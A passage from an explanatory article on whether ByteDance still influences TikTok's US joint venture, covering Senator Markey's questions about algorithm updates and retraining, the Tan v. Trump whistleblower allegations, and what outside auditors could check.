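Senator Edward Markey, who had opposed the 2024 law as rushed, wrote to the venture's chief executive, Adam Presser, on 29 May 2026. Markey thought the licence was itself the kind of continuing relationship with ByteDance that Congress had meant to end. He asked for a copy of the licence and whether ByteDance had handed over the code once or would keep monitoring and overseeing it.

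If the venture received a single copy of the algorithm and its own engineers now maintain it, ByteDance can influence the feed only through what was already in the code at the transfer, and reviewers can take their time looking for it. If ByteDance keeps supplying updates, each one is a new chance to change the ranking, and the arrangement looks much more like the "cooperation" over the algorithm that the law forbids.

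Markey's main argument about updates is a hypothetical case in which ByteDance sends an urgent security fix that also contains a malicious change to the algorithm. The venture could install the update immediately, which would protect users from hackers but also let in the malicious change, or delay it for a thorough review, which would leave the security hole open. ByteDance could decide when to force this choice on the venture.

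The venture could avoid part of this dilemma by separating security fixes from other changes. Security fixes are often small and should rarely need to touch the ranking weights, so reviewers could install them and hold back everything else. But the reviewers would need engineers who understand the code well enough to isolate a fix, and even a small fix may depend on a larger change that ByteDance has already made. Markey asked whether the venture could install urgent fixes before finishing its review, and what safeguards would apply.

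### What retraining changes

The venture's other safeguard is retraining. In a December 2025 memo, the company said it would retrain the algorithm on American data to ensure the feed was "free from outside manipulation" (Fortune, 2025). Whether retraining ensures this depends on which part of the ranker someone has manipulated.

Retraining on new data changes the ranker's predictions of how users will react. It doesn't necessarily change the filters, any special rules or the value the platform puts on each reaction, because people set those separately.

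In the earlier made-up example, a 3% penalty on a protest video's score of 0.612 let a cooking video with 0.600 take its place. Suppose retraining the model only on Americans' data raises the predicted chance that this user will finish the protest video from 62% to 63% and leaves the cooking video's score unchanged. The protest video now scores 0.618 before the penalty and 0.599 after it, so the cooking video still ranks higher despite the retraining.

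Retraining is more useful against a slant in the model's predictions, but some of the old behaviour could survive if the venture started from ByteDance's weights and trained them only a little further. Starting from random numbers would leave nothing of the old weights. The data may also carry over an old bias. If the previous ranker rarely showed videos about Tibet, the records contain few examples of Americans watching them, so the new model has little evidence that anyone would.

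Markey asked which models the venture would retrain, on what kinds of data and by when. He wrote that in four months the venture had released little information about either safeguard or any timetable for them. He wanted answers by 18 June.

### The whistleblower's allegations

The most detailed description of continuing ties comes from Tan v. Trump. Two engineers who own shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, and in Meta filed the case in March 2026. A former ByteDance employee, using the name John Doe, joined them in April.

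Ballou, their lawyer, alleges that the venture has too few engineers to run the app without ByteDance. He says it also shares ByteDance's legal, audit and personnel staff and uses its internal software for everyday work. According to the petition, the venture's new data scientists need help from colleagues in China to write searches of American data, and the results often go back to ByteDance for testing. The two companies allegedly approve new features together, including one in early 2026 that collects users' precise locations.

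Doe has not sworn to the allegations about staff, software and data, which appear only in the petition that Ballou signed. Doe's affidavit has six short paragraphs about his former job, his education, his family in China and his fear of retaliation. His lawyer has said that Doe can answer questions under oath if required. Sworn testimony would make his account much stronger evidence.

He also has a financial interest in the case. He says the sale cost him his job and reduced the value of his ByteDance shares. He had left by early April, so he could have observed the joint venture from inside for at most eleven weeks, when any new company would still depend on its former parent for some things. Even if he is right about those weeks, the same may not have been true in the autumn.

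Other parts of the petition rest on records that anyone can check. According to Ballou, Apple and Google both list a ByteDance subsidiary, TikTok Pte. Ltd., as the publisher of the American app. The app has the same identification number in Apple's American store as in its stores for Russia, Iraq, Serbia and Pakistan. These records don't prove his conclusion that the American and foreign products are identical, because most of the ranking happens on servers. The same app could display the results of one ranker in Ohio and another in Belgrade. The listings are better evidence that ByteDance still helps distribute the app.

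TikTok's own statements also support him. In May 2024 its lawyers told the D.C. Circuit that an entirely new team would need years to learn the code well enough to maintain it, and that engineers would need ByteDance's software tools, "which the Act prohibits". TikTok had reason to exaggerate, because it was trying to show that a sale was impossible. The venture also inherited experienced staff from Project Texas rather than starting with a new team. Still, the company should be able to explain how it solved in 2026 a problem it had told a court was impossible to solve.

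An anonymous former TikTok employee told Fortune in 2024 that the American security unit had its own copy of Lark, the company's messaging software, on Oracle's servers. The unit rarely used it because colleagues elsewhere couldn't join, the employee said, and staff made decisions on a version that ByteDance controlled in China. This account makes Doe's claim about shared software more believable, though it describes the company before the sale.

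TikTok's 2024 privacy policy allowed other companies in its corporate group to access user data remotely only "as needed". *Decoding the Legalese* (2026), a study of corporate privacy policies, found that TikTok had dropped those words in the 2026 version. The change permits wider access, but it isn't evidence that anyone has used it.

Tirol's letter is the closest thing to a company reply on data. She wrote that ByteDance's staff and systems "are prohibited from directly accessing or retrieving data" in the secure American environment. She and Doe could both be right, because a ban on direct access doesn't stop an American employee from running a search and sending the results to a colleague in Beijing. To settle the point, someone would have to examine logs of what left Oracle's cloud as well as who entered it.

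The government has asked the court to dismiss the case without deciding whether the allegations are true. It argues that the challengers sued too late, because the 90-day limit ran from Trump's order of 25 September 2025, and that their losses don't entitle them to sue. The challengers say the 90 days began when the deal closed in January. On 20 July the court left the motion to the judges who will hear the full case, and it had not ruled by mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*. If the government wins on either ground, the court may never examine ByteDance's role in the app.

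### What an outsider could check

TikTok's US venture promised transparency reports and outside certification when it began. But the standards it named, such as ISO 27001, concern information security, so an auditor would check who can access a system and how the company protects data. The venture could pass such an audit even if its recommendation algorithm lowered the scores of protest videos by 3%.

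For outsiders to check the algorithm, the venture would have to publish other information. The most basic is the date a retrained model began choosing videos and the share of users it served, so that researchers could compare the feed before and after. The venture could also say whether training began from ByteDance's weights and who now sets the values and special rules. An independent auditor could run the same videos through the old and new rankers and publish the differences. None of this would require releasing source code. Neither the founding announcement nor the passages of Tirol's letter that the Justice Department quoted contain such information.

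Researchers can do some of the work without the company's help. Ibrahim and colleagues' dummy accounts from 2024 provide a baseline for New York, Texas and Georgia. Researchers could repeat the procedure, although a presidential election was under way in 2024 and the available videos have changed since. A second set of accounts in Canada, starting from the same videos in the same week, would help separate changes in the American ranker from changes in the news.

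Comparing the American and Canadian feeds could test the company's account of the retraining. If a large study found that the two feeds still responded to the same viewing history in almost the same way, the retraining had probably changed very little. A difference would not show that Oracle or the White House had tilted the American feed, because a model that learned from Americans should behave somewhat differently, and Canadians have different tastes.
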